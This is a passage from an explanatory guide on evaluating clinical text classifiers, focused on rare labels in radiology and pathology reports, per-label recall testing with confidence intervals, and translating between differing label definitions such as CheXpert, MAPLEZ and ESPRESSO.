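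A prompted language model needs no local training examples but can still do worse on rare diseases. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested models on diagnosis, which is harder than finding a condition that a report already states. Eight small open models named the right disease first in about 40% of the less rare cases and in at most 5% of the ultra-rare ones. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 22.4% on the ultra-rare cases when it reasoned before answering.

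Micro F1 can hide a failed label, as it did with the missed fractures in the earlier example, and gives developers little reason to fix one. In the following invented results on another 10,000 reports, the classifier never marks free air.

| Label | Present | Correct marks | Wrong marks | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 4,000 | 3,800 | 200 | 200 | 0.95 |
| Pleural effusion | 3,000 | 2,850 | 150 | 150 | 0.95 |
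| Free air | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The micro F1 is 0.949. It would have been 0.950 if the classifier had found all 20 free-air reports, so a developer who tunes for micro F1 has almost no reason to improve performance on that label. Published scores can be just as uninformative about rare labels. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025) reports an overall F1 of 0.836 for its report labeler and notes that rare labels "posed a challenge".

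### Rare cancers at an unfamiliar registry

The largest test of rare labels at new sites comes from American cancer registries, which collect pathology reports from laboratories in their area. De Angeli, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Class Imbalance in Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, used 2,059,758 reports from seven registries. They trained a convolutional network, an older and smaller design than today's language models, on six registries, then tested it on held-out reports from those six and on reports from the seventh. They repeated this, leaving out each registry in turn.

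The network assigned each report one of 645 histologies (tumour types by cell and tissue) and, separately, one of 327 subsites (parts of the organ). Two histologies account for 41% of the reports. Another 31 occur only once in the dataset, so no classifier could be both trained and tested on them.

The table gives average F1 scores in percent, micro first and macro second.

| Training method | Histology, familiar registries | Histology, unseen registry | Subsite, unseen registry |
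|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 80.1 / 40.9 | 77.5 / 35.5 | 67.2 / 32.7 |
| One network, class weights | 78.9 / 41.0 | 77.0 / 36.8 | 67.0 / 33.7 |
| Two-phase training, class weights | 79.4 / 51.7 | 76.3 / 37.7 | 65.4 / 32.9 |
| Ordinary ensemble of 12 | 81.2 / 44.6 | 78.8 / 38.4 | 69.0 / 34.9 |
| Class-specialised ensemble of 12 | 80.9 / 48.1 | 77.8 / 40.0 | 67.5 / 36.6 |

On histology, the single network lost 2.6 points of micro F1 at the unseen registry and 5.4 points of macro F1. On subsite it lost 4.2 and 7.4. (The paper's discussion cites macro drops of 14 and 16 points as evidence against this network, but its tables show that they belong to two-phase training with class weights.)

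De Angeli and colleagues name class imbalance as one cause of the drop. When they compared one registry with the other six, common cancers had similar shares in both, but the shares of rare cancers differed widely. This fits their explanation but doesn't show how much of the drop class imbalance caused, because they suspect the registries also word their reports differently. Class weights, which make errors on rare classes count for more in the loss, narrowed the macro gap for histology by only 1.1 points, from 5.4 to 4.3, and widened it for subsite.

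An ordinary ensemble trains 12 networks on all the data and averages their outputs. In the class-specialised ensemble, each network first trains on its own group of classes of similar frequency, such as the 50 most common histologies, and then on all the data. Another network learns to combine their outputs. At unseen registries, the class-specialised ensemble had the best macro F1 on both tasks, about 4 points above the single network, while the ordinary ensemble had the best micro F1. A hospital that wants alerts about rare conditions would prefer the specialised version, although a macro F1 of 40% is still poor.

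Two-phase training leaves out the 50 most common classes at first, then continues on the full dataset. Combined with class weights, it raised the macro F1 for histology by almost 11 points at the familiar registries but by only 2 at the unseen one. For subsite, the gains were about 9 points and 0.2 points. A developer who had tested only on familiar registries would have picked this method, so a hospital shouldn't accept a vendor's claim about rare labels unless the test reports came from a source that wasn't in the training data.

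### Learning a label from a handful of reports

Other researchers have looked for methods that need fewer examples. Lin, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *PromptRad*, trained a classifier on 32 labelled liver CT reports. Ordinary fine-tuning adds an output layer with random starting values to a language model, and 32 reports are too few to train that layer well. PromptRad avoids the new layer by using the existing ability of its language model, PubMedBERT, to fill in missing words.

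The program adds a sentence with a blank, such as "The radiology report is related to ____." PubMedBERT scores every word in its vocabulary for the blank, and a sigmoid converts the score for "cirrhosis" into the probability of the cirrhosis label. If a label has several words, the highest score counts. Lin and colleagues took extra words from UMLS, the medical dictionary used in the rare-disease searches, so that either "hcc" or "hepatoma" can indicate hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer. Training adjusts the whole model so that the right words score highly. In a second version, another language model generates 100 wordings for the added text, and the program keeps the one that works best.

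Two senior radiologists labelled seven findings in reports from one medical centre. The training reports came from a pool of 773 written between 2008 and 2014, and the 325 test reports were written between 2015 and 2017. Haemangioma, a benign tumour of blood vessels, was the rarest finding.

| Method | Macro F1, % | Haemangioma F1, % |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the label's name | 55.8 | 98.3 |
| PubMedBERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 58.6 | 37.7 |
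| PromptRad, handwritten sentence | 83.7 | 88.4 |
| PromptRad, generated wording | 89.2 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 88.7 | 95.1 |

The gain over ordinary fine-tuning is large, and the common labels improved too. With more than 128 training reports, however, both methods passed 90% macro F1. The UMLS synonyms contributed little. They added only two words in total, and macro F1 was about one point lower without them. For haemangioma, searching for the word did better than any of the models, because radiologists nearly always use that word. The same kind of search scored zero on fatty liver, because the reports don't use the label's formal name, "steatosis".

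PromptRad has not been tested on a label as rare as free air. Haemangioma appears in 12% of the training pool, so each sample of 32 reports held two or three cases. Lin and colleagues drew those samples to keep the findings in proportion, which they could do only because they already had labels for all 773 reports. If the example hospital picked 32 reports at random, it would have a 6% chance of getting even one with the condition that appears in 0.2% of its reports. PromptRad also uses one cutoff for all seven labels. The only large language model in the comparison is GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

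Results were worse in *Classification of Radiological Text in Small and Imbalanced Datasets* (Beliveau, Kaas and colleagues, 2024), which tested classifiers on Danish brain MRI reports of epilepsy patients. One task was to classify how certain the radiologist was of focal cortical dysplasia, a malformation of the brain's surface. Of 1,122 reports, 877 were negative and only 66 definitely positive. A Danish BERT model had the best macro F1, at 0.75. A few-shot method called SetFit reached 0.66, and Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, given English translations, reached 0.53. Two clinicians agreed well on these labels, with a kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

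Beliveau and colleagues concluded that none of the models was accurate enough to classify reports without human supervision. They suggest using one to set aside the negative reports, so that people only have to label the rest. In the test split, one of the better models correctly labelled 159 of 176 negative reports but also labelled 2 of the other 49 reports as negative, so this approach saves work but misses a few cases.

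Rarity can't be the only reason for the gap between the two studies. The Danish models also did poorly (at best 0.71) on hippocampal abnormalities, even though 73% of those reports were abnormal. The radiologists described features there without giving a diagnosis, whereas PromptRad's liver findings mostly have names. The language models in the Danish study are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but learning from few reports remains difficult. *QureRadEmbed* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model built to represent radiology reports. Classifiers based on it had a macro F1 of 0.48 when trained on 100 labelled X-ray reports, compared with 0.41 for the general model it was built from.

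### What the remedies cost the common labels

Class weights are the simplest remedy, but they don't add any new phrasing to the training data. When Blanchard and colleagues added them to their network, the cornea label's highest-scoring phrase became "carcinoma eye", but its score was still only 0.10. They had more success with keywords. They mixed short artificial documents made of a label's names from UMLS into the training data, and "cornea eye" then scored 0.79.

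Rebalancing the data also has drawbacks. Oversampling repeats the reports that carry rare labels. De Angeli and colleagues decided against it because a network trained repeatedly on the same few reports tends to memorise them. They tried undersampling, which discards reports of common classes. The mildest version raised macro F1 for histology at unseen registries by 2.6 points but lowered micro F1 by 10.

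Developers can also create new training text. In *Paying Per-label Attention for Multi-label Extraction from Radiology Reports* (2020), Schrempf, Watson and colleagues had 230 head CT reports from Glasgow and 31 labels, some of which occurred only once. They made 180 sentences by filling in templates such as "There is no [label]" and "There may be [label]". In *Can GPT-3.5 generate and code discharge summaries?* (2024), Falis, Gema and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to generate 9,606 whole documents covering 114 rare diagnosis codes, then trained three networks on them.

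| Remedy | F1 on rare labels, % | Micro F1 on all labels, % |
|---|---|---|
| Class weights, Blanchard and colleagues | 37.5 → 41.2 | 84.0 → 82.8 |
| UMLS keywords, Blanchard and colleagues | 37.5 → 45.4 | 84.0 → 84.5 |
| Template sentences, Schrempf and colleagues | 53.4 → 76.6 | 90.6 → 92.8 |
| GPT-3.5 documents, network CAML | 6.6 → 11.9 | 53.7 → 53.5 |
| GPT-3.5 documents, network LAAT | 14.5 → 15.0 | 57.3 → 57.2 |
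| GPT-3.5 documents, network Multi-Res CNN | 13.9 → 17.7 | 55.7 → 54.7 |

The middle column shows macro F1, calculated over the 114 rare codes in the GPT-3.5 rows and over all labels in the other rows. The keyword figures are for histology, tested on reports from the same registries as the training data. On a larger set of over 4 million reports, keywords raised macro F1 by 3.3 points and barely changed micro F1, while class weights raised macro F1 by 0.6 points and lowered micro F1 by 3.

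Templates appear to give the most improvement for the effort, but Schrempf and colleagues had no separate test set and reported scores on the same reports they had used to tune their models. Most of the gain came from negative and uncertain mentions. For positive mentions, macro F1 rose only from 0.76 to 0.82. Templates repeat the label's name, so models can't learn synonyms from them, and many of the labels the best model missed were worded as synonyms or subtypes it had not seen, such as "arteriovenous malformation" for a congenital abnormality.

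A language model could in principle write documents with that variety, but GPT-3.5 mostly copied the diagnoses as the prompt worded them. Four clinicians rated its documents 2.2 out of 5 for acceptability on average, against 4.6 for real ones. Sixteen of the 114 codes had no real training examples, and the networks trained on the added documents correctly predicted only one of those 16. A current model would write better text, but adding more of it eventually stops helping. In *RadAnnotate* (2026), adding synthetic reports based on 50 expert-labelled ones raised F1 on the scarcest category from 0.61 to 0.70 at one synthetic report per real one, and adding more made little difference.

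The equivalent remedy for a prompted language model is to edit the prompt. *Ran Score* (2026) reports that fracture recall rose from 50% to 100% after radiologists helped revise it. Percentages this round often come from a handful of cases, so the number of fractures matters as much as the improvement.

The example hospital would do best to start with a list of names and synonyms for each rare label, because it can use the list as keywords in a prompt or a plain search. It should avoid undersampling. Whichever remedy it chooses, it has to remeasure performance on the common labels afterwards.

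### Checking each label

The hospital makes a table with one row per label. The first column gives the number of positive training reports, which a vendor should be able to supply. A prompted language model has no such number, so the hospital records the prompt's definition of the label instead.

Next, someone counts the distinct phrasings of the label by collecting the words that support it in each positive report, removing mentions of size and side, and merging duplicates. Twelve reports written from the same template count as one phrasing. The hospital already has a list of local wordings from its coverage audit, and can run each one through the classifier to find the ones the classifier misses, without any new expert labels.

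The table also records whether the training labels came from expert readers, rules, another classifier or a language model. If they came from an older tool, the hospital checks a few dozen of the positives by hand, or all of them if there are fewer.

The last entry is recall on reports that experts have labelled, with a 95% interval. For a recall of r on n positive reports, the Wilson interval, which works for small samples, is

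(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Wheater, Mair and colleagues (2019), in *A validated natural language processing algorithm for brain imaging phenotypes*, reported recall with intervals for a rule-based program, using 700 Scottish brain scan reports. Recall was 100% for metastases (interval 91% to 100%), 75% for subdural haematoma, a bleed between the brain and the skull (41% to 93%), and 50% for recent deep infarcts, a kind of stroke (15% to 85%). The infarct figure is based on only four cases, of which the program found two, so it gives almost no indication of how the program would do on the next hundred.

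Even deliberate sampling can leave very few cases. Drexel and colleagues made sure to include some rare entries among the 200 reports in their reader study, but had only four reports each for lung fibrosis, emphysema and oedema. If a classifier gets all four right, the confidence interval still extends down to 51%.

The hospital should set its requirement before it sees any results. Suppose it wants the lower end of the interval to be at least 80%. If the classifier finds all n positive test reports for a label, the lower end is n / (n + 3.84), so a label with fewer than 16 positive reports can't meet the requirement. The hospital marks such a label as untested. Its table might begin like this, with invented figures.

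| Label | Training positives | Phrasings | Source of labels | Recall (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 3,000 | 140 | radiologists | 57 of 60: 95% (86–98%) | passes |
| Fracture | 150 | 22 | older rules | 8 of 20: 40% (22–61%) | fails |
| Free air | 20 | 3 | language model | 4 of 4: 100% (51–100%) | untested |

The hospital shouldn't present an untested label to users as if it worked. It can hide the label or show it with a warning until the local test set contains enough cases to test it. For free air, the phrase search that sends reports to a reviewer stays in place until then.

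## Translating between label sets and testing the translation

A classifier can apply a label reliably and still mislead a hospital if its developers defined that label differently from the hospital. The hospital therefore has to work out how the classifier's labels correspond to the ones it wants, and how many cases the translation misses or wrongly includes.

Label sets for the same kind of scan differ a lot. In *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, Abdalla and Fine (2023) compared the label sets of two public datasets, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, and one commercial chest X-ray classifier, and found less than 50% agreement between them. The two public sets have 14 labels each but share only seven, and labels with the same name may not mean the same thing.

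### How two labels can differ

The lymphadenopathy label in CT-RATE shows how much a loose definition can matter. GPT-5.4 and the original labels agreed on it in 79.4% of reports, which sounds tolerable, but Yamagishi and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.309 for lymphadenopathy, compared with 0.884 over all 18 labels. By those figures, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 70% of the reports. Some disputes were about negated phrases or the abbreviation "LAP" rather than small lymph nodes, so a better definition wouldn't settle all of them.

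Two programs can disagree even when they use the same label set. CheXbert uses CheXpert's 14 labels and was trained on its output, yet *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* reports a disagreement rate between the two on cardiomegaly of 39.1% in the Boston data and 13.7% in data from the US Veterans Affairs hospitals. A label's meaning evidently depends on the program's rules or training examples as well as on the label's name. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that anyone who publishes labels document the tool, its version, its rules and how it handles uncertainty. A hospital can ask a vendor for the same information.

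Labels also differ in breadth. The prompt in *Ran Score* counts healed fractures and compression deformities as fractures, which is too broad for a hospital that wants alerts about new ones. Such a label would cause false alarms, and nobody could separate out the new fractures without going back to the reports. A label can also be too narrow and miss cases, although several narrow labels together may cover what the hospital wants.

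Labels also differ in whether they name a finding or a diagnosis. "Infiltrate" describes something visible on an X-ray, whereas "pneumonia" is a diagnosis that also depends on symptoms and blood tests. In *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, "infiltrate" was among the labels that readers of reports agreed on most often, but "pneumonia/infection" was not. The pattern was similar in *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, where six radiologists labelled 100 chest X-ray images twice and agreed most on descriptive and broad labels.

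This can't be the whole explanation, because radiologists also disagree about some findings. *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (2019), a dataset card from the Radiological Society of North America, lists over 90% agreement for pneumothorax and support devices but low agreement for pneumonia and for the finding of consolidation. Still, translating "infiltrate" into "pneumonia" is riskier than most translations, because it adds a diagnosis that the radiologist may have deliberately left open.

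Label sets also handle uncertain findings differently. Some count a possible finding as present and others give it a separate value, while *Ran Score* leaves uncertain cases out of its reference labels. "Heart size is stable" is even harder to label, because it doesn't indicate whether the heart was already enlarged. *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* warns that older labelers can put an abnormal X-ray under "no finding" if the radiologist wrote only "no interval change". In that case, the abnormality is described in an earlier report that the classifier doesn't read.

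### Four tools on Scottish brain scans

The most detailed comparison of tools built on different definitions comes from brain imaging. In *Understanding the performance and reliability of NLP tools*, Casey, Davidson and colleagues (2023) ran four existing programs, unmodified, on head CT reports from two groups of Scottish patients. The 750 reports from NHS Fife were all from patients over 65 in a delirium study. The other 1,487 came from Generation Scotland, a population study of adults of all ages across several regional health boards.

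Clinicians labelled the reports for ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked vessel), small vessel disease (damage from the brain's smallest arteries) and atrophy (loss of brain tissue). They followed the labelling guidelines written for EdIE-R, one of the four programs. EdIE-R is a set of handwritten rules developed on reports from the Lothian and Tayside health boards. SemEHR is the dictionary-based program from the rare-disease searches. ESPRESSO is a set of rules written for American hospitals. ALARM+ is a neural network based on PubMedBERT and trained on reports of stroke patients in Glasgow. It can output "uncertain", so Casey and colleagues tested it once with uncertain findings counted as absent and once with them counted as present.

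The F1 scores below are in percent, with Fife first and Generation Scotland second.

| Program | Ischaemic stroke | Small vessel disease | Atrophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdIE-R | over 93 / 93 | 98 / 98 | 99 / 96 |
| ALARM+ | 90 / 87 | at least 90 in both | 99 / 91 |
| ALARM+, uncertain counted as present | 90 / 83 | at least 90 in both | 99 / 91 |
| ESPRESSO | 74 / 77 | 77 / 78 | not covered |
| SemEHR | 74 / 66 | 92 / 81 | 89 / 73 |

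The next table gives the lower of the two groups' figures for precision and then for recall, again in percent. (It leaves out SemEHR on atrophy, because the figures printed for it repeat those for small vessel disease and don't fit its F1.)

| Program | Ischaemic stroke | Small vessel disease | Atrophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdIE-R | 88 / 98 | 98 / 97 | 98 / 93 |
| ALARM+ | 80 / 94 | 96 / 85 | 84 / 100 |
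| ALARM+, uncertain counted as present | 71 / 94 | 96 / 85 | 84 / 100 |
| ESPRESSO | 90 / 58 | 90 / 68 | not covered |
| SemEHR | 50 / 96 | 72 / 91 | – |

EdIE-R has the best scores partly because the test used its own definitions. Results by health board give a rough idea of how much scores fall on unfamiliar reports when the definitions stay the same. EdIE-R's F1 for stroke was 100% in Lothian (only 70 reports) and in Tayside and Fife, but 91% in Grampian and 89% in Glasgow, so it lost about ten points on unfamiliar reports. ALARM+ scored between 86% and 88% everywhere, including Glasgow, where its training reports came from, so something other than unfamiliar reports must have limited its scores.

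The error analysis suggests that the problem was ALARM+'s definitions. ALARM+ counted phrases such as "ischaemic change" and "micro-vascular change" as ischaemic stroke, whereas the clinicians counted them as small vessel disease. Every such report adds a false alarm for stroke and can also add a miss for small vessel disease, which is consistent with ALARM+'s lower precision on stroke and lower recall on small vessel disease. The two weaknesses may therefore share a cause, which someone who saw only the scores could miss. More training data labelled with the same definitions would not have fixed either.

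The same problem occurs with atrophy. ALARM+ was trained on labels that counted every mention of atrophy as positive, even when it was normal for the patient's age. It therefore marked "brain volume is preserved for age" as atrophy. SemEHR did too, but the clinicians did not. Such phrases were more common in Generation Scotland and in reports on younger patients. In people under 50, the F1 for atrophy was 94% for EdIE-R, 72% for ALARM+ and 26% for SemEHR. A hospital that tested these programs only on elderly patients would hardly notice the difference in definitions.

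Counting uncertain findings as present also reduced performance most in younger patients, whose reports contained more phrases such as "this may be an old infarct" (an infarct is tissue killed by a blocked vessel). It lowered ALARM+'s F1 for stroke from 92% to 80% in patients under 50, but only from 90% to 84% in patients over 70.

The mismatch is clearest for ESPRESSO, which its developers wrote to find silent brain infarcts, which are visible on a scan but never caused a recognised stroke. The patients in their study had no known stroke before the scan or in the 30 days after it. Casey and colleagues needed a label for any ischaemic stroke, old or recent, and ESPRESSO's closest label was silent infarct. Its precision was at least 90%, but its recall was as low as 58%, as one would expect if it targeted only some of the strokes.

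The results don't show how much of that low recall comes from the definition. If ESPRESSO marked only silent strokes, and 60% of the strokes in the reports were silent, a recall of 58% would mean it found almost all the silent ones. If 90% were silent, it would have missed about a third of them. It may not be possible to tell from a report alone which strokes were silent, because that depends on the patient's history.

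Casey and colleagues also tried to get around the differences in definitions by comparing the programs with an expert's reading of the Fife images. ALARM+ and EdIE-R then had the same F1 for atrophy, 80%. For stroke, SemEHR came first at 74%, followed by ALARM+ at 68%, EdIE-R at 66% and ESPRESSO at 47%. (The paper's abstract gives ALARM+ 80% for stroke, but its precision of 85% and recall of 57% work out at 68%.)

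This removes EdIE-R's advantage but introduces another mismatch. The expert found a stroke on 459 images, whereas the clinicians found one in only 272 reports, largely because radiologists don't always mention old strokes again. Because well over half of the images show a stroke, a program that marks too many reports will often be right by luck, which probably helped SemEHR. Image readings are useful for choosing labels to train an image model, but they can't show whether a classifier labelled the report's text correctly.

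### How merging labels changes the score

Researchers often merge labels so that they can score classifiers with different label sets on the same test, and the merging itself can change the result. In the ChestPheNoT study, CheXbert's F1 for findings marked as present fell from 88.1% to 80.1% on Boston reports when Yu and colleagues scored it in another label set. In that second label set, its F1 was 82.6% on reports from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

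The other label set comes from *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers, 2024). They built MAPLEZ, a labeller in which a language model answers a series of short questions about each finding. To test it, they labelled 350 Boston and 200 NIH reports by hand. Under their rules, "Consolidation" includes pneumonia, and "Lung Opacity" includes atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), consolidation, pneumonia, oedema and lung lesions.

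Merged labels also need a rule for conflicts. The order of priority is "present", "uncertain", "stable", then "absent", and "absent" applies only if the report rules out the group's main finding. For example, if a report reads "Mild atelectasis. No pneumonia.", "Lung Opacity" becomes "present" because of the atelectasis. "Consolidation" becomes "not mentioned" instead of "absent", since ruling out pneumonia doesn't rule out every other kind of consolidation.

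Merging labels can raise or lower a score without any change in the classifier. If the classifier marks consolidation where the readers chose pneumonia, it makes two errors in the original label set, a false alarm and a miss, but none after merging. If it wrongly marks atelectasis in a report on clear lungs, it makes one error in the original set and two in the merged set, because "Lung Opacity" is now wrong as well.

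Yu and colleagues warn that their model's advantage over CheXbert on the relabelled Boston reports is partly due to the merging. They note that Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, which had no training for the task, also scored higher than CheXbert there, at 82.4%. On the NIH reports, with the same merging rules, it scored 81.4% and fell behind CheXbert, while the trained 3-billion-parameter model still beat CheXbert by 2 points (95% interval 0.5 to 3.7). The trained model's advantage is therefore more convincing on the NIH reports than on the Boston reports, where it was only 1.2 points and could have been due to chance.

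The scoring rule can matter even more than the label set. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also ran CheXbert on the 350 Boston reports and got an F1 of 93.9%, almost 14 points higher than the 80.1% that Yu and colleagues report. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues counted uncertain findings as present and took a weighted average over seven labels, whereas Yu and colleagues counted only findings marked as present and pooled 12 labels. That gap is larger than the 8 points that CheXbert appeared to lose by moving to the new label set, so a hospital shouldn't compare F1 scores from different papers, even for the same classifier and reports.

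The results are much worse when the classifier must also tell present, absent and uncertain findings apart. CheXbert's macro F1 over those three values was 94.8% on the Boston reports in its own label set, 66.9% in the MAPLEZ set and 56.9% on the NIH reports. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 89.8%, 67.5% and 58.7%, respectively. Both models did worst on uncertain findings, which were also more common in the NIH reports, and this lowers the score there further.

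Some of the apparent errors come from the conflicting definitions of "stable". MAPLEZ has a separate category for findings described as stable, which Yu and colleagues merged into "uncertain". About two thirds of the text their model copied to support an uncertain label was wording such as "stable" or "unchanged". The language model that judged the evidence had to reject such wording, which partly explains why it accepted only 42% of the evidence for uncertain findings, compared with 89% for present ones.

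### Whether a new prompt is enough

With a prompted language model, a hospital can describe the labels it wants without retraining, which appears to make translation unnecessary. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues argue that users can adapt their method to new labels by replacing the names of the abnormalities in the prompts. Their results partly support this. Prompts with little more than the names had an average F1 of 92.2% on the Boston reports and 88.8% on the NIH reports, compared with 93.6% and 91.4% for the full MAPLEZ prompts, which include synonyms and subtypes of each finding.

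The averages obscure a large failure on consolidation. In the NIH reports, F1 for this label was 60.4% with the plain name and 95.1% with the full prompt. Four other labelers, including CheXbert, scored between 48% and 61%. The reference labels probably count something as consolidation that the five labelers don't, since it is unlikely that all five would be so poor at recognising it, and most did far better on it in the Boston reports. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues labelled the test reports themselves and developed the prompts on 100 other labelled NIH reports, so the 95.1% mainly shows that the prompt matches their definition. That is still useful, since a hospital also wants a classifier that follows its own definition, but the hospital would have to write that definition down first.

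Longer prompts didn't help every label. The full prompt lowered F1 for atelectasis in the NIH reports from 87.1% to 81.8%. The full MAPLEZ also missed oedema when radiologists wrote "vascular congestion", which the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers changed the list of findings and ran the system on other types of scan report, its F1 was 88.7% for CT, 88.4% for MRI and 82.7% for PET, but each sample had only about 40 reports. The language model is an adaptation of Llama 2, so a current model would probably do better.

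*Ran Score* tests new labels more directly. It defines 21 labels for chest X-ray reports, including several that CheXpert lacks, and uses Qwen3-14B to assign them. Six radiologists independently labelled 300 Boston reports, and a label counted if at least four agreed. With the first version of the prompt, macro F1 was 0.753. The model already did well on some new labels, such as interstitial lung disease (0.97) and emphysema (0.90), but failed on others.

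| Label | F1, first prompt | F1, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trachea and Bronchus | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| Mediastinal Other | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Pleural Other | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Cavity and Cyst | 0.57 | 1.00 |

A label name like "Mediastinal Other" is too vague to show exactly what belongs under it. Radiologists reviewed the errors and added synonyms, clarifications and examples to the prompt, which raised macro F1 to 0.956. However, they revised and scored the prompt on the same 300 reports, so this score is too optimistic, as the paper acknowledges. The score before these changes is a better guide to what a hospital can expect from an untested prompt.

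The authors then applied the prompt, developed on English reports, unchanged to 150 reports from a Chinese hospital and its affiliated community hospitals. Accuracy was at least 95% on 16 of the 21 labels but only 89.3% for lung opacity and for pneumonia. These results are encouraging, but only 4% of the reports had consolidation, so a classifier that never marked it would be 96% accurate. The reference labels also leave out uncertain cases, and the printed confidence intervals are too narrow because they are those for a sample of 300, not 150.

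The prompt didn't transfer equally well to other models. On the English reports, accuracy for enlarged cardiomediastinum was 95.7% with Qwen3-14B, 86.7% with DeepSeek-R1 and 82.3% with GPT-4o-mini. These models are now old, but these differences are a reason to repeat the test whenever a vendor changes the model behind a prompt.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) is a much larger test of a label set defined in a prompt, although its five labels are types of mistakes in a report, not medical findings. The researchers gave Qwen3 reports from two hospitals in Yunnan, China. F1 was 0.94 or higher for mistakes with explicit criteria, such as confusing left and right, and 0.83 for contradictions between the description and the conclusion, which require more interpretation. Sensitivity and specificity were both 0.99 on 95,582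 reports from the first hospital and averaged 0.94 on 44,839 reports from the second. The same two radiologists labelled both hospitals' reports under the same protocol, so the study shows how well a prompt carries over to a new hospital but not to new definitions.

The best current models can apply a clear label set very well. GPT-5.4 reached a kappa above 0.80 with the radiologists' labels on 17 of the 18 CT-RATE labels, and a majority vote of three models did so on all 18. But the researchers wrote the prompt for the same 18 labels that the radiologists were using. (The PromptRad results of Lin and colleagues don't test translation either, since they cover seven liver findings at one centre.)

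A longer label list may reduce the need for translation. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a labeler with 76 categories, trained on labels from a language model. The labeler extends the approach of CheXGPT, which has 13 categories. The description gives no accuracy for the labeler itself, and each additional category needs a definition that someone must compare with the hospital's.

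A hospital that uses a prompt can change its labels without retraining a model. Someone still has to decide what each label means, put that into the prompt, and test the result on reports that nobody used while revising it.

### The same problem in medical coding

Medical coding is the largest example of unfamiliar labels. Hospitals assign International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes to each patient's stay. When American hospitals moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in 2015, the number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,000 to about 70,000, and a classifier trained on the old codes had no examples of most of the new ones.

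Official tables link ICD-9 codes to ICD-10 codes, but many old codes correspond to several new ones. For example, ICD-10 often records which side of the body is affected. If the old code didn't record this, no table can supply it, and a person or program has to reread the notes. A language model can use the written description of a code it has never seen, but the description may leave out rules that human coders follow. Falis and colleagues found that trained networks do badly on unseen codes even when given artificial training documents.

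### Writing the mapping table

The hospital starts by making a table with one row for each label it wants. In each row, it records the classifier's closest label and how the two labels are related. The match is *exact* if both definitions cover the same reports, *broader* if the classifier's label covers more than the hospital wants, and *narrower* if it covers less. If each label covers something the other leaves out, the hospital records both *broader* and *narrower*. If nothing corresponds, it records *no match*.

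For the example hospital and the CheXpert labels, a few rows might look like this.

| Label the hospital wants | CheXpert label | Relation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | Pleural Effusion | exact | use it |
| New fracture | Fracture | broader | use it as a filter, then have a person check for old fractures |
| Any lung opacity, including atelectasis and oedema | Lung Opacity | narrower | combine it with the labels for the other opacities |
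| Free air under the diaphragm | none | no match | keep the phrase search |

Each row should also record how both label sets treat uncertain, stable and old findings, and findings that are normal for the patient's age. These details can make a label that looks like an exact match broader or narrower. For instance, CheXGPT's label "subdiaphragmatic gas" looks like an exact match for free air. Taken literally, it could also include gas inside a loop of bowel under the diaphragm, as in the Chilaiditi sign, which is usually harmless. The hospital should enter the label as "broader" until someone checks the definition.

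Once the table exists, software can apply the mapping, for instance through dictionary edits like those of Delbrouck and colleagues, but it can't determine whether the entries are right.

### Measuring what the mapping loses

To test the table, two clinicians independently read the same local reports and label each one under the classifier's definition and the hospital's, preferably in separate passes so that one answer doesn't influence the other. They compare their labels before settling any disagreements. If they often disagree under the hospital's definition, the hospital has to improve it first, because no classifier can be scored fairly against it.

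Agreement figures from another hospital cannot replace this step. For *RadGraph* (2021), two radiologists marked up reports from Boston and Stanford under the same rules. Their agreement (kappa) on how the terms in a report relate to one another was 0.841 for the Boston reports and 0.397 for the Stanford reports. The researchers suggest that the gap may be due to the hospitals' different shares of intensive-care patients and the denser wording of the Stanford sentences.

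The hospital then makes three comparisons. First, it uses the mapping table to translate the labels that clinicians assigned under the classifier's definition, and compares the result with the labels they assigned under the hospital's definition. This gives the score that a perfect classifier would get with this mapping. Second, it compares the classifier's output with the clinicians' labels under the classifier's definition, which measures the classifier's errors. Third, it translates the classifier's output and compares it with the clinicians' labels under the hospital's definition, which measures the performance that users would experience.

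As an invented example, suppose a program like ESPRESSO is run on 400 reports. Of these, 100 describe an ischaemic stroke of any kind, and 60 of those strokes were silent. The clinicians would need the patients' records to tell which strokes were silent. The program marks 54 of the 60 silent strokes, 4 of the other 40 strokes, and 2 of the 300 reports without a stroke.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall |
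|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier with this mapping | 60 of 60: 100% | 60 of 100: 60% |
| Program under its own definition | 54 of 60: 90% | 54 of 60: 90% |
| Program with this mapping | 58 of 60: 97% | 58 of 100: 58% |

The program is good at its original task, and almost all of the loss in recall comes from the mapping. Removing every error the program makes would only raise recall from 58% to 60%. The hospital would need a program with a broader label, or a second program that covers the remaining strokes. The losses from the mapping and from the program's errors don't add up exactly, because errors can cancel. For example, the program's 4 marks on strokes that weren't silent are wrong under its own definition but correct under the hospital's.

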